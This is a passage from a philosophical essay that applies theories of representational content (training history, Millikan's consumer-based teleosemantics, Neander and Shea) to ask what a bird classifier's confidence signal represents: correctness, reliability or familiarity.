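The premise that training preserves weights because of their effects is also open to question. Natural selection works on a population whose members vary, and those with useful traits leave more offspring. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, works on a single network and adjusts each weight according to how a small change to it would affect the loss. There is no population of heads to choose from, so one could say the algorithm adjusts the head rather than selects it.

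One part of this objection is that mutations are random while changes to weights are not. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that both processes still give a clear sense to the idea of a goal and the difference between normal and abnormal pursuit of it. Butlin compares the two processes in more detail. In both, a population or system receives inputs from an environment, its outputs have effects, and feedback determines which of its features persist. He grants that the analogy is imperfect, but in both cases one can explain why a feature exists by citing the effects of earlier features of its type. The premise seems to need only this kind of explanation. The head's present weights result from the losses on its earlier outputs.

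A harder problem is that things can persist because of their effects without having a function. Butlin mentions the philosopher Christopher Boorse's example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, though poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin does not offer a general definition that excludes such cases. He follows Nicholas Shea in counting learning from feedback among the processes that create functions, partly because learning, like natural selection, builds complex abilities to bring about outcomes robustly. (A later section covers Shea's view that function and information fix the content together.) Butlin adds that forms of learning have functions themselves, because evolution or a designer produced them. The gas leak has neither feature, so this is a reasonable place to draw the line.

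The argument requires only functions, not goals. According to Butlin, a system has goals only if its learning is sensitive to how its outputs affect its later inputs. A head that learns from the gate's payoff on separate photographs has no goals in this sense, since accepting one answer does not affect which photograph comes next. But it can still have the function of indicating something.

The view leaves out some confidence signals. It covers the largest softmax probability, because classifiers are usually trained with log loss, which scores their probabilities against the correct class. But the agreement among five sampled answers is a count, and nobody adjusted any weights to make it indicate anything. If the count has a function, that function comes from the engineers who decided to use it.

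Finally, a network could have the right weights without the right history. Landau and Keren discuss Swampman, an imaginary being that comes into existence by chance with the same physical organization as an ordinary person. If only evolutionary history fixes content, Swampman's states represent nothing. A network's random starting weights could likewise happen to equal those of the trained bird classifier. It would give the same 890 "high" outputs, but if training fixes content, none of them would be a misrepresentation. Landau and Keren report that Shea accepts a similar conclusion about Swampman but holds that its states can acquire content as it learns from feedback.

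The view can more easily explain why an ordinary copy of the trained classifier has content, since the copy exists because training produced the original. But Cappelen and Dever question even this case, asking whether a program that learned from photographs of ducks on a computer in Oslo is still about ducks when someone emails it to Austin. They find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people settle them in the course of using these systems.

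### The label or the feature

Suppose the network named nearly all the sharp training photographs correctly, and the head learned to output "high" when a photograph was sharp. One could say that the output's function is to indicate correctness, because the loss compared it with right/wrong labels, or that its function is to indicate sharpness, because responding to sharpness is how the head lowered the loss. If "high" represents sharpness, the head makes no mistake when it outputs "high" for a sharp photograph that the network misnamed.

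Philosophers disagree in the same way about the frog. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Karen Neander's view that the similar state in toads represents small, dark, moving things, because its function is to respond reliably to them, even though its usefulness came from helping toads catch flies. Their own argument about Othello also requires a state's function to be the means by which it helps, rather than the end result. If activations could only represent what the loss measured, they would represent the next move and not the board.

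A compromise is to say that the activations that track sharpness represent sharpness, while the output represents what the label recorded, because the loss compares the output with the label. This gives a sensible answer for sharpness. But it leaves open whether the output represents correctness or reliability, because the label recorded whether each answer was right, while the best output was a proportion.

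Buckner proposes that a representation's content depends on future learning rather than the past. The content is whatever error-correcting learning would most likely revise the representation to indicate better, if it revised it at all. For example, his three-year-old daughter called a tiger at the zoo a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past abilities do not explain why this was a mistake. But she would predictably learn to tell them apart, so Buckner concludes that her concept already meant cats. On this theory, a frog that never learns to stop snapping at pellets has no content of this kind.

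Buckner argues that a system can detect errors from its present input, so his account requires neither knowledge of the future nor a teacher who already knows the right content. Someone who mistakes a decoy for a duck expects it to quack and have feathers, and notices when it does not. Learning then reduces errors like this one, without anything in the system specifying what a duck is. Buckner does not base content on learning from labels, because there a programmer or an oracle has already determined the right content, which is what the theory is supposed to explain.

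The bird classifier's head learned from labels and may never be trained again, so Buckner's theory does not directly give it a content. But we can borrow the theory's idea and ask what "high" would come to indicate if the developer continued training the head on right/wrong labels. Suppose marsh tits and willow tits put the network into the same state. If further training changes only the head, as some developers arrange for their probes, the best output for this state remains 0.9, and the signal ends up indicating reliability. If the training also changes the network underneath, the network can learn to separate the 18 marsh tits from the 2 willow tits. The head could then output 1 for the marsh tits and 0 for the willow tits, lowering the average loss from 0.09 to 0. The signal would then move toward indicating correctness.

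A loss of 0 would not by itself show that the network had learned to tell the birds apart, because a large enough network can memorize 20 photographs. Buckner's model of learning guards against this by having fewer units in its middle layer than in its input, so it has to compress its inputs rather than simply store them.

The forward-looking approach therefore gives an answer where the label alone did not, but the answer depends on which weights the developer would allow to change. If the developer has no plans to retrain the classifier, it is hard to say which kind of further training is most likely. It is also odd if two identical classifiers give "high" for the same willow tit and only one is mistaken because their developers have different plans.

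### From function to representation

The premise that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating assumes that the signal represents something. A heart has a function but represents nothing, so having a function is not enough to make something a representation. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes a related objection to teleosemantics in general. Natural selection does not presuppose representation, but according to the paper it can fix a state's content only if the system already has an organized use for that state.

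Suppose a developer trains two identical heads on the same right/wrong labels, then connects only one to the gate. Training gave both heads the same function, if it gave them any. If the objection is right, the unconnected head's output may still represent nothing. A defender of the training view could reply that the loss used the output during training. But the algorithm that computed the loss already had the right/wrong label, and used the output only to adjust the weights. The gate has no label, so it relies on the signal alone to determine whether to accept an answer or hand the photograph over.

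## Millikan's view that use by a consumer fixes the content

On Ruth Millikan's theory, every representation has a producer, the mechanism that makes it, and a consumer, the mechanism that uses it. Its content is what must be the case for the consumer to do its job. The head that isn't connected to the gate has no consumer, so on this theory its output represents nothing. The connected head's consumer is the gate, so what its output represents depends on the gate's job.

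### Proper functions and Normal conditions

Millikan uses "proper function" in the sense in which the heart's function is pumping, not thumping. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, stresses that a mechanism may perform its proper function only rarely. The eyeblink reflex is often triggered needlessly, but it exists because it occasionally keeps something out of the eye. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, gives the example of male hoverflies, which dart after pebbles, distant birds and tiny midges, and only very occasionally after a female. The function of the chase is still to catch females, because the few chases that reached one explain why hoverflies still chase.

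The occasions of success also determine what a sign represents. Millikan uses "Normal explanation" for an explanation of how things of some type performed their function on the occasions when they did. A Normal condition is a circumstance that such an explanation has to mention. It need not be common. Most sperm never meet an egg, but the presence of an egg is a Normal condition for a sperm's performing its function.

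A complete explanation of any success would mention a great many circumstances, including gravity. Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, says that the theory therefore uses the least detailed Normal explanation. One can then find the content of a sign in three steps:

1. Identify the consumer and its proper function.
2. Look at the past occasions on which consumers of that type responded to the sign and performed this function, so that the type persisted.
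3. Find the condition that the least detailed explanation of those successes has to mention. This is what the sign represents.

### The honeybee's dance

Millikan often uses the example of a honeybee that has found nectar. It returns to the hive and dances in a figure of eight, waggling along the middle stretch. The length of this stretch varies with the distance to the nectar, and its angle to the vertical varies with the direction of the nectar relative to the sun. The dancer is the producer, and the bees that follow the dance and fly out are the consumers, whose function is to collect nectar. On the flights that explain why bees still respond to dances in this way, there was nectar at the place they flew to. So a dance represents nectar at the place it directs the bees to, and it misrepresents if the nectar is somewhere else.

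The dance belongs to a large system of possible dances, and what Millikan calls a mapping rule connects differences between dances with differences in the world. If a dance is 10 degrees further from the vertical, the nectar is 10 degrees further from the direction of the sun. Shea (2013), in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, points out that the rule gives a content even to a dance that no bee has performed before. Perhaps no bee has ever danced at 84 degrees, but such a dance would still represent nectar 84 degrees from the sun. Similarly, a pattern on a chameleon's skin has the function of hiding the animal even if no chameleon has had that pattern before. Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, calls such a function "derived", because it comes from the function of the mechanism that produced the item.

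Millikan treats the mapping as the basic relation of representing, with functions added to explain error. Shea argues that representing depends entirely on the functions. Two sets with the same number of members can usually be paired one-to-one in many ways, most of them arbitrary. The bird classifier's signal has two values, so "high" can be paired with either a right answer or a wrong one. Only the gate's behavior gives a reason to prefer the first pairing, since accepting an answer on "high" is useful if the answer is right. Shea's criticism seems correct, but it doesn't undermine Millikan's way of finding the content.

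### What the gate needs

The theory applies only if the gate has a history. Suppose the developer tried it on the 1,000 photographs and kept it because it scored 680 points, compared with 430 for accepting everything. Its function is then to let right answers through and hold wrong ones back. Accepting an answer earned a point when the answer was right, so "high" represents that the answer is right. When the answer was wrong, handing the photograph over was better than accepting the answer, so "low" represents that the answer is wrong.

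Unlike the facts about training, this gives a reason to choose between correctness and reliability. Ten accepted answers came from unreliable states but were right, and each earned a point, while eighteen came from reliable states but were wrong, and each lost five. Reliability explains why a right answer was likely, but the points depended on whether the answer was right. The "high" for the willow tit was therefore a misrepresentation, and the one for the pencil puffin was accurate.

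The theory also handles two difficulties for the correlation view. "High" does not represent that the bird fills the frame, however strong the correlation, because the gate earns nothing from large birds as such. It also does not represent that the network's internal score is above 0.5, because a wrong answer with a high score still lost five points, even though the score caused the gate to accept it. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a frog gets no food from the image on its retina, and reads Millikan as holding that the frog's state therefore represents food, not the image.

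The content also depends on how finely the consumer responds to the signal. If the head outputs a number between 0 and 1 and the gate accepts answers at 0.9 or above, the gate treats 0.91 and 0.99 alike, so for the gate they have the same content. Suppose the developer replaces the gate with a component that assigns one reviewer to a photograph at 0.8 and three reviewers at 0.4. A single answer is either right or wrong, so nothing about it corresponds to the difference between these numbers. This way of assigning reviewers works because about 80% of the answers marked 0.8 are right, and about 40% of those marked 0.4. So when a consumer makes graded use of the number, its content is less about whether the particular answer is correct and more about how often answers with that number are correct.

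The gate's history may not always single out correctness. Suppose the developer scored the trial with an answer key that listed some willow tits as marsh tits, so the gate got points for a few wrong answers. Millikan defines a Normal explanation as the preponderant one for the cases where the function was performed, and most of the points did come from right answers. But "the answer matches the key" explains every point. If the developer kept the gate only because of its score, it is hard to see why we should prefer the explanation that covers fewer points. If the gate was kept because visitors who relied on its answers found them useful, the case for correctness is stronger. So mistaken labels, which were a problem for the training view, can also be a problem when content depends on the consumer's history.

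### Three consumers of one number

Many systems use the same signal in several places. Suppose the developer adds two more components that respond to "low", tests each on the same 1,000 photographs, and keeps both because they work.

One consumer is a queue that selects photographs for a person to label, so that the developer can add them to the training set. Labeling a photograph subtracts 1 point. A photograph of an unfamiliar kind adds 10 points for its value to the next round of training, and a familiar one adds nothing. The queue selects the 110 photographs marked "low", of which 20 are unfamiliar, so it scores 200 − 110 = 90 points. Labeling all 1,000 photographs would score 300 − 1,000 = −700 points, since only 30 are unfamiliar.

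The other is a routine that runs the network again on a cropped copy of the photograph, to replace an unreliable internal state with a new one. This helps if the first state was unreliable and otherwise wastes computing time. Of the 110 photographs marked "low", 93 had put the network into an unreliable state.

| Consumer | Response to "low" | Succeeds when | "Low" outputs for which this held |
|---|---|---|---|
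| Gate | Hands the photograph to a person | The answer is wrong | 60 of 110 |
| Queue | Sends the photograph for labeling | The photograph is unfamiliar | 20 of 110 |
| Routine | Runs the network again | The internal state is unreliable | 93 of 110 |

On Millikan's theory, "low" represents a different condition for each consumer. For the queue, it represents unfamiliarity, although it is wrong about 82% of the time. The hoverfly's case is similar, since the benefit of labeling the few unfamiliar photographs makes up for the many wasted labels.

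One might object that the routine is there to get more right answers, in which case "low" would represent a wrong answer for it too. David Papineau, who holds a theory similar to Millikan's, has a reply. In *Teleosemantics* (2016), he says that a component's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to produce, at the level of analysis where we treat it as a single part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood. Pumping also helps supply the body with oxygen, but if the lungs fail, the heart is still doing its job. Likewise, the routine does its job if it replaces an unreliable state, even if the new state leads to another wrong answer. This reply works only if the developer kept the routine because it replaces such states. If the developer looked only at the number of right answers, it is unclear which description of the job is correct.

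The choice of consumer matters more for "low" than the earlier choice of reading did for "high". Suppose the network correctly names a robin half hidden by leaves, but does so from an unreliable state, and robins are common in the training set. The "low" for this photograph is inaccurate for the gate and the queue but accurate for the routine. Only 20 of the 110 "low" outputs have the same accuracy for all three consumers, 10 of them accurate and 10 inaccurate.

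### Whether one number can have three contents

Millikan holds that content is always relative to a function, so a sign that has two functions can have two contents at once. For example, when the chair of a meeting says "The meeting is adjourned", the sentence has two truth conditions. The first is that the chair is adjourning the meeting, which requires the right person and the right time. The second is that the proceedings then stop. If the members debate three more motions, the sentence was true by the first condition and false by the second. The "low" for the robin could likewise be accurate for one consumer and inaccurate for another.

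Bergman (2024), in *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, defends the view that one vehicle can have several contents. Bergman calls the set of contents that a theory assigns to a representation its indeterminacy profile, and notes that the theory may still exclude most contents. In the bird example, no consumer's success depends on whether the bird fills the frame, so the profile does not include that condition.

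Alternatively, one could say that there are three vehicles, because the computer copies the number to three places in memory, and each copy has one consumer and one content. On both descriptions, the "low" misled the same components about the robin, so the choice between them seems to matter little. Either way, asking whether the signal was wrong makes sense only if one says for which consumer. Calibration error is a suitable measure for the gate, but the relevant error for the queue is the number of familiar photographs it sends for labeling.

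A critic may find it odd that the developer can remove a content by disconnecting the queue, when the network stays the same. The correlation view had a similar consequence, because adding a second signal could deprive the first of its content. But there the first signal lost its content even if every component went on using it as before. Disconnecting the queue changes what the number does, so it is more plausible that it also changes what the number represents. (Gates that a developer adds after training raise a separate question about which history counts, which a later section covers.)

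### Whether "low" reports or instructs

A "low" seems both to mark an answer as wrong and to make the gate hand the photograph over. Millikan uses an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe to distinguish these roles. When a list of groceries does not match what is in the bag, the mistake is in the bag if the list is a shopping list, but in the list if it is an inventory of what someone bought. The shopping list has directive content, about what is to be done, and the inventory has descriptive content, about how things are.

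According to Millikan, a representation is directive if it has the function of guiding its consumer to bring about the condition it represents. It is descriptive if the condition it represents must hold for the consumer's response to succeed in the way that explains why the consumer exists. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the closet can help someone stay dry by design, rather than by luck, only if the umbrella is there.

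Some representations are both descriptive and directive, and Millikan calls these pushmi-pullyu representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. One example is a hen's food call to her chicks. The call is directive because its function is to make them come and eat, and descriptive because coming does them good only if there is food. Millikan thinks such signs are more primitive than beliefs or desires. The call leads a chick straight to the action, without the chick having to form a belief that there is food, combine it with a desire to eat and work out what to do.

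The gate works in the same way, so for the gate "low" is a pushmi-pullyu representation. Its directive content is that the gate should hand the photograph over, and its descriptive content is that the answer is wrong. The gate handed over all 110 photographs, so every directive was satisfied, but the description was accurate in only 60 cases. Conversely, if a software fault released one of those 60 wrong answers to a visitor, the description would be accurate but the directive would not be satisfied.

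On Millikan's method, "low" means "wrong" rather than "probably wrong", even though 50 of the 110 answers were right. Papineau explains why using the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Suppose that most of their "eagle" calls are responses to clouds and airplanes. Looking up for no reason does a monkey very little harm, and ignoring an eagle may kill it, so the habit is beneficial even if most calls are false alarms. But looking up helps only when there is an eagle, so the call represents an eagle. Under the gate's scoring rule, "low" likewise improves the overall score as long as more than one in six of the answers it marks are wrong. When a particular handover helped, it was because the answer was wrong, and the odds explain only how often this happens.

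The developer could also connect the signal so that it looks purely descriptive. Suppose the number goes to a planner that also receives the penalty for a wrong answer and works out whether to accept. About 45% of the answers marked "low" are right. With a penalty of 5, accepting is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 83%, so the planner hands these photographs over. With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold is 33%, so the planner accepts the answers. "Low" does not direct the planner to accept or to hand over, because the action also depends on the penalty.

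Artiga argues, however, that adding pushmi-pullyu representations to Millikan's theory makes all representations pushmi-pullyu. On Artiga's formulation, a representation directs an effect if it is supposed to make its consumer produce that effect. But the theory defines a representation as something with a consumer that has the function of producing some effect, so every representation directs something and none is purely descriptive. One could reply that the planner's input has no single action as its condition of satisfaction. But one could also describe its effect more generally, as making the planner allow for a greater chance of error, and it is unclear why this would not count. The gate's "low" is directive on either view, while whether the planner's input is directive depends on how general a directive can be. Shea has since proposed a test for directive content, which the next section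 describes.

### Contents that the producer cannot detect

The philosopher Paul Pietroski objects to Millikan's theory using an imaginary species called the kimu, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. The kimu are color-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This keeps them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for this reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the brain state represents a place free of snorf, since this is what made climbing useful. Pietroski thinks this is implausible, because a kimu may never have seen a snorf, could not recognize one, and would run happily toward a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf.

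Millikan accepts the conclusion and replies that we should distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Nutritional value is invisible, so it cannot cause a perception, yet a tortoise can surely represent something as food. Carolyn Price, who also defends this approach, argues that avoiding snorf is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red, so Millikan's interpretation makes better sense of what the kimu do. But wanting to see something red seems a good enough reason to climb, and the flag test seems to support that explanation.

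The bird classifier provides a close parallel to Pietroski's example. Suppose, as before, that the head has learned to output "high" for sharp photographs, and the developer keeps the gate because the network usually names sharp photographs correctly. On Millikan's view, "high" represents a right answer, although the head responds only to sharpness. A test similar to the flag test is to give the network sharp photographs of bird species it has never seen. The network misnames them, and the head outputs "high" for every one. Most engineers would call these outputs errors, and they are errors on Millikan's theory too. Pietroski's example is more persuasive partly because the kimu enjoy seeing red whether or not it protects them, whereas the gate passes sharp photographs only as a way of passing right answers.

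Karen Neander's theory, discussed earlier in connection with toads, looks to the producer rather than the consumer. According to the encyclopedia's account, Neander holds that a perceptual system has functions to respond to certain things, meaning that those things cause it to change state. A state represents whatever the system has the function of producing it in response to. Evolution cannot have selected a system for a sensitivity the system never had. A frog's eye cannot detect nutrition, so the frog's state represents something small, dark and moving, and the kimu's state represents red.

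This theory has to explain why the frog's state does not represent the light reaching its eye, which also causes it. Neander adds that if the system was selected for responding to a nearer cause and, by that means, to a more distant one, the state represents the more distant one. A state can still misrepresent. For example, a frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand, which is not small.

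For the head that responds to sharpness, Neander's approach suggests that "high" represents a sharp photograph, and that it was accurate for the birds the network had never seen. For a detector of unfamiliar photographs, it suggests that the signal represents familiarity, whatever the gate does with the output. Correctness is harder to accommodate because the marsh tits and the willow tits put the network into the same state, so whether the name was right made no difference to the signal. Reliability depends on the past record of a kind of state, but the head responds to the state, not the record.

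So the theory may give some confidence signals none of the three contents. But Neander offers it only for sensory and perceptual representations, and a number about the network's own answer is probably neither. The theory may also be too strict about perception. Todd Ganson objects that some visual cues to distance have a statistical relation to distance but no causal one, and that Neander's theory cannot explain how we use them to see distance. A confidence signal that uses internal states which merely tend to accompany right answers is similar to these cues.

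Neander and Peter Schulte argue that Millikan's theory assigns contents that conflict with theories of vision, which hold that the brain represents surface features such as shape and color before deeper properties such as being food. In *How Frogs See the World* (2012), Schulte calls relying on intuitions about frogs a dubious strategy and proposes an empirical test instead. Their argument is a good reason to say that activations early in the bird classifier represent edges or sharpness. It is a weaker reason to say the same of the signal that leaves the network, because engineers explain the gate's successes and failures by whether the signal was right about the answer.

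### Whether the consumer needs information

Critics have also worried that Millikan's account makes contents too detailed. A frog benefits from catching a fly only if the fly carries no disease and no crow is waiting nearby, so the frog's state might represent healthy food with no crow around. Similarly, a right answer is useful to the website only if a visitor reads it, so "high" might represent that the answer is right and someone will read it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Millikan replies that a state could represent these extra conditions only if its producer were sensitive to something that carried information about them. Nothing that reaches the frog's eye carries information about disease, and nothing in the photograph carries information about whether anyone will read the answer.

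This reply uses facts about the producer, while the three-step method uses only facts about the consumer. Many readers took Millikan's early theory to be about consumers alone, but Millikan rejects this interpretation. In later writings, Millikan puts more weight on the producer and holds that a representation produced in the Normal way always carries information about its content.

Shea argued in 2007 that consumer theories need an explicit input condition. We often explain why an action succeeded by saying that the representation behind it was true. But if "true" only means that the condition the action needed for success was met, this amounts to saying that the action succeeded because the condition for its success held, which is hardly informative. For simple systems, Shea proposed that the state must also have carried correlational information about the condition it represents, and that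 this must be part of the explanation of why the system exists.

The condition rules out random signals. Suppose the head gives "high" to 890 photographs chosen by chance. The gate would accept about 805 right answers and 85 wrong ones and score about 383 points. A developer who compared this only with accepting nothing might keep the gate. Every point came from a right answer, so the consumer's successes alone suggest that "high" represents correctness. But an answer marked "high" is no more likely to be right than any other. On Shea's proposal the signal therefore represents nothing, which seems correct. Millikan could probably reach the same conclusion, since no training gave the random head the function of helping the gate.

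The input condition does not rule out any of the actual signal's three contents. "Low" raises the probability of a wrong answer from 9.5% to 55%, of an unfamiliar photograph from 3% to 18%, and of an unreliable state from 12% to 85%. The signal therefore carries information about all three, and each consumer depends on a different one.

### Finding a consumer inside a network

The gate, the queue and the routine are separate components, and the developer could remove any one of them. Inside a network, the boundary between producer and consumer is harder to identify. Papineau thinks one individual could in principle contain both. A monkey's visual system could produce an "eagle" state that its motor system uses. A consumer can also be a producer. Some parts of the visual system detect edges, and other parts use their output to construct representations of whole objects. An edge detector's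 output represents an edge because the part that uses it treats it in a way that suits an edge.

In the model trained on Othello moves, the predicted moves depended on the activations that seemed to encode the board, which is evidence that later parts of the network use those activations to choose moves. The chosen moves are legal only if the activations encode the board correctly, so on a consumer theory the activations represent the board.

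One could look for an internal confidence signal in the same way, by changing the activations that predict accuracy and seeing whether the model abstains more often. If nothing changes, the activations may have no consumer that uses them as a confidence signal, even if a probe can read accuracy from them. But a change in behavior would not be enough to fix the content. Each layer of a network uses many activations from the layer before, and training adjusts all the layers together to lower one loss, so it may be impossible to isolate a part that has its own function and ask which condition explains its success. Biologists can do this for the heart because the body has parts with fairly distinct effects. Whether a given network has such parts is an empirical question, and the answer could differ between signals in the same network.

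In an earlier paper, Papineau questioned whether talk of representation is appropriate at all outside language and everyday psychology, since simple biological systems lack features that beliefs and desires have. The 2016 account is more permissive. It applies to any producer and consumer with suitable functions, so a gate with no beliefs or desires can be a consumer if it has such a function. The function of the bird classifier's gate depends on a developer who tried it, wanted right answers and decided to keep it.

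## Shea's view that function and information fix the content together

Millikan's theory requires a consumer, and it may be impossible to say which part of a network that is. Shea's theory, in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), does not require one. On his view, a system's internal states get their content from the correlations with the world that explain how the system as a whole does what it has come to do.

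Shea offers the theory for states below the level of conscious thought, such as those that guide a reaching hand, and does not extend it to beliefs and desires. One of the book's cases is a small trained network that sorts objects into two boxes, so the theory should also apply to a classifier with a gate.

### Task functions

Shea introduces the theory with an imaginary machine that moves along a line to a charging point. It has four internal quantities:

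- *r* rises with the machine's distance from the start of the line.
- *t* stays at a level that corresponds to the location of the charging point.
- *δ* is *t* − *r*.
- *a* depends on *δ* and sets the speed of the wheels.

If the charging point is at 10 and the machine is at 3, *δ* is 7 and the machine moves forward. At 10, *δ* is 0 and it stops. If someone then pushes it to 12, *δ* is −2 and it moves back. The machine was not built with the right value of *t*. At first *t* changes at random from time to time, so the machine goes to one place after another. When the machine happens to reach a charging point and recharges, *t* keeps its current value.

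Reaching the charging point is the machine's task function, which has two requirements. One is that the outcome is robust, meaning that the system can produce it in response to a variety of inputs and succeeds under a variety of outside conditions that could have affected the result. The machine meets this requirement because it gets there from many starting points and after many kinds of push. A ball that constantly shakes itself will also reach the bottom of a shallow crater from many starting points, but it does not respond to any input, so the outcome isn't robust in Shea's sense.

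The other requirement is that something in the past explains why the system now produces the outcome. Shea accepts three processes that can stabilize an outcome: natural selection, learning from feedback, and the outcome's contribution to keeping an individual organism alive. Shea keeps the list short because a general rule that anything which persists because of its effects has a function would give functions to the leaking gas hose and to a small rock that stays on a river bed because it holds a larger rock in place above it. Learning stabilizes the machine's outcome, since recharging fixed *t*.

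Alternatively, a designer may have intended the system to produce the outcome. Shea counts this as a source of task functions but sets it aside for most purposes. A designer's intentions already have content, so they cannot explain where content comes from in the first place.

Robustness alone would not distinguish success from failure. Suppose a fault changes *t*, and the machine now goes just as robustly to a spot with no charger. This is a failure because recharging at the old spot explains why the machine has its disposition to travel to one place. A machine that came together by chance a moment ago would have no such history, so its movements could be neither successes nor failures. (A later section discusses systems without a history.)

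In the bird classifier, the network, its confidence signal and the gate form a system whose outcome is that right answers go through and wrong ones do not. This outcome seems robust, because the system often achieves it across species and lighting conditions. If the developer trained the signal on the gate's score, learning stabilized the outcome. If the developer only tested the finished system and kept it, the function looks more like a product of design and depends partly on what the developer wanted.

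### Correlations that a system can use

The second ingredient is what Shea calls exploitable correlational information. An item *a* being in state *F* carries this information about *b* being in state *G* if there are regions within which

P(*Gb* | *Fa*) > P(*Gb*), or P(*Gb* | *Fa*) < P(*Gb*),

for a single reason throughout. A region may be a stretch of space and time or some other collection of cases. For the classifier, *Fa* could be the signal's being "high" and *Gb* the answer's being right, since "high" makes a right answer more probable.

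The requirement of a single reason excludes cases where a learned expectation is right about something new only by luck. In Shea's example, a certain shade of green on meat is a sign of harmful bacteria. Someone who has learned this also avoids leaves of the same shade, which happen to contain a toxin. The expectation about leaves is right only by accident, because the shade indicates toxin in leaves and bacteria in meat for different reasons.

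This definition is very broad, and "high" satisfies it for correctness, familiarity, reliability and many other conditions. Shea requires the correlation to have held in the region where the outcome was stabilized, strongly enough to explain that outcome. It need not be the strongest correlation. A very weak one might explain why an animal flees from a certain kind of shadow, because being eaten is so harmful. The theory also doesn't need a neutral population of photographs. Adding 200 drawings to the uploads made familiarity the best correlate of "high", but on this theory it would not change the content, because the drawings played no part in stabilizing the outcome.

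### Unmediated explanations

On Shea's view, a component represents a condition if it correlates with that condition and the correlation plays an unmediated role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. This explanation covers both how the outcomes of those functions were stabilized and how the system produces them robustly. Shea calls such a correlation unmediated explanatory information.

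A correlation's role in an explanation is mediated if the explanation works only when we add a further correlation. Suppose a lamp at one end of the line makes the brightness fall steadily along it. Then *r* correlates with brightness as well as with position. But its correlation with brightness helps to explain how the machine reaches the charger only if we add that brightness correlates with position. The correlation between *r* and position needs no such addition, so *r* represents position. The role of the correlation between *r* and the activity of the machine's own sensors is also mediated, so *r* does not represent that activity, although it may correlate with it more closely than with anything outside the machine. Similarly, *δ* represents the distance to the charging point. If noise makes *r* too high, the machine stops short, and the misrepresentation explains the failure.

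The same reasoning applies to "high". The gate lets right answers through because "high" correlates with right answers. One could instead cite its correlation with reliable states, familiar birds or high internal scores, but one would then have to add that the network is usually right in those cases. So "high" represents correctness.

Shea gives the example of a rainforest frog that lays its eggs in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the look, smell and usual location of the plants. On some theories, it would represent the plants, because they explain why those cues occur together. Shea says that it represents water, because laying eggs in a pool outside a plant would not be a failure. Similarly, the head may recognize right answers by the reliable states that usually precede them, but the gate still succeeds when it accepts a right answer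 from an unreliable state.

Shea's account refers to the system's components and what they jointly achieve, without treating any single component as the consumer. This is useful when several components affect behavior together. In an experiment by Mante and colleagues that Shea discusses, monkeys saw moving red and green dots, and a cue indicated whether to report the main color or the main direction of motion. The evidence suggests that one network in the prefrontal cortex kept track of both, and that the cue determined which one affected the monkey's eye movement. On motion trials, color information had almost no effect on the choice. But the network still represented color, because its ability to keep track of both and select one explains how the monkeys got their reward in both kinds of trial.

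### Running the test on the bird classifier

Shea adds a test for which correlation is the explanatory one. A condition is a good candidate for the content if, with everything else held fixed, strengthening the component's correlation with it would most increase the system's chance of performing its task function, and weakening that correlation would most decrease the chance. For example, if noise causes a certain value of *r* to occur at the right position only 95% of the time, raising this to 100% would help the machine more than making *r* track brightness perfectly, since brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

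For the bird classifier, keep the gate and its scoring rule as they are, and let "high" track one condition perfectly:

- If "high" tracked correctness, the gate would accept the 905 right answers and score 905 points.
- If it tracked reliability, the gate would accept 880 answers, 860 of them right, and score 860 − 100 = 760.
- If it tracked familiarity, the gate would accept 970 answers, 890 of them right, and score 890 − 400 = 490.

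The actual score is 680. Making "high" a better guide to familiarity would therefore make the gate worse, because it would accept 48 familiar photographs that it now rejects and that led to wrong answers from unreliable states.

Weakening the correlations gives the same ranking. Suppose ten "low" outputs that matched a condition change to "high". The gate loses 50 points if those outputs had marked wrong answers and about 20 if they had marked unfamiliar photographs. If they had marked unreliable states, it loses about 27 on average, because some of those states led to right answers.

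The test also deals with the rival correlates discussed under correlation. The bird filled the frame in 500 photographs, so a signal that tracked this perfectly could score at most 500 points. The signal's correlation with the internal score is already perfect, so it cannot be strengthened.

The result is expected because the gate's scoring rule depends on whether answers are right, but this is how function is supposed to determine which correlation matters in Shea's theory. If the task had been to collect unfamiliar photographs, the theory would have assigned the same signal a different content, even with the same 1,000 cases.

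### What would make an earlier stage represent reliability

A signal earlier in the process could have a different content. Suppose the developer replaces the head with two stages. The first sorts the network's internal states into reliable and unreliable ones, perfectly for simplicity. The second compares the name with the place where the photograph was taken and rejects, for example, a "marsh tit" from a region where only willow tits live. Suppose the second stage catches all 20 wrong answers that came from reliable states and rejects no right ones. "High" then goes to 860 right answers, and the gate scores 860.

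The natural explanation is that the first stage removes answers that come from untrustworthy states, and the second removes wrong answers that come from trustworthy ones. On this explanation, the first stage represents reliability, and its output for the willow tit photograph was accurate even though the final output was "low". If both stages represented correctness, the explanation would leave out the difference between their functions.

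The evidential test by itself suggests otherwise, because the gate would score 905 instead of 860 if the first stage tracked correctness perfectly. Shea says the test is only fallible evidence, and describes a milder version of this problem in the network that sorts objects into boxes. Each unit in its middle layer responds to one object, and the output layer responds to the object's category. Confusing two objects of the same category does no harm, so making a middle unit a better guide to the object or to the category would improve the sorting equally. Shea concludes that the unit represents the object, because otherwise the explanation would overlook a step the network uses.

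For the two-stage classifier, the test favors correctness, so the case for reliability depends entirely on which explanation of the processing is better. This is reasonable if one can identify the two stages independently, as one can here but perhaps not in a large network.

### One signal with several uses

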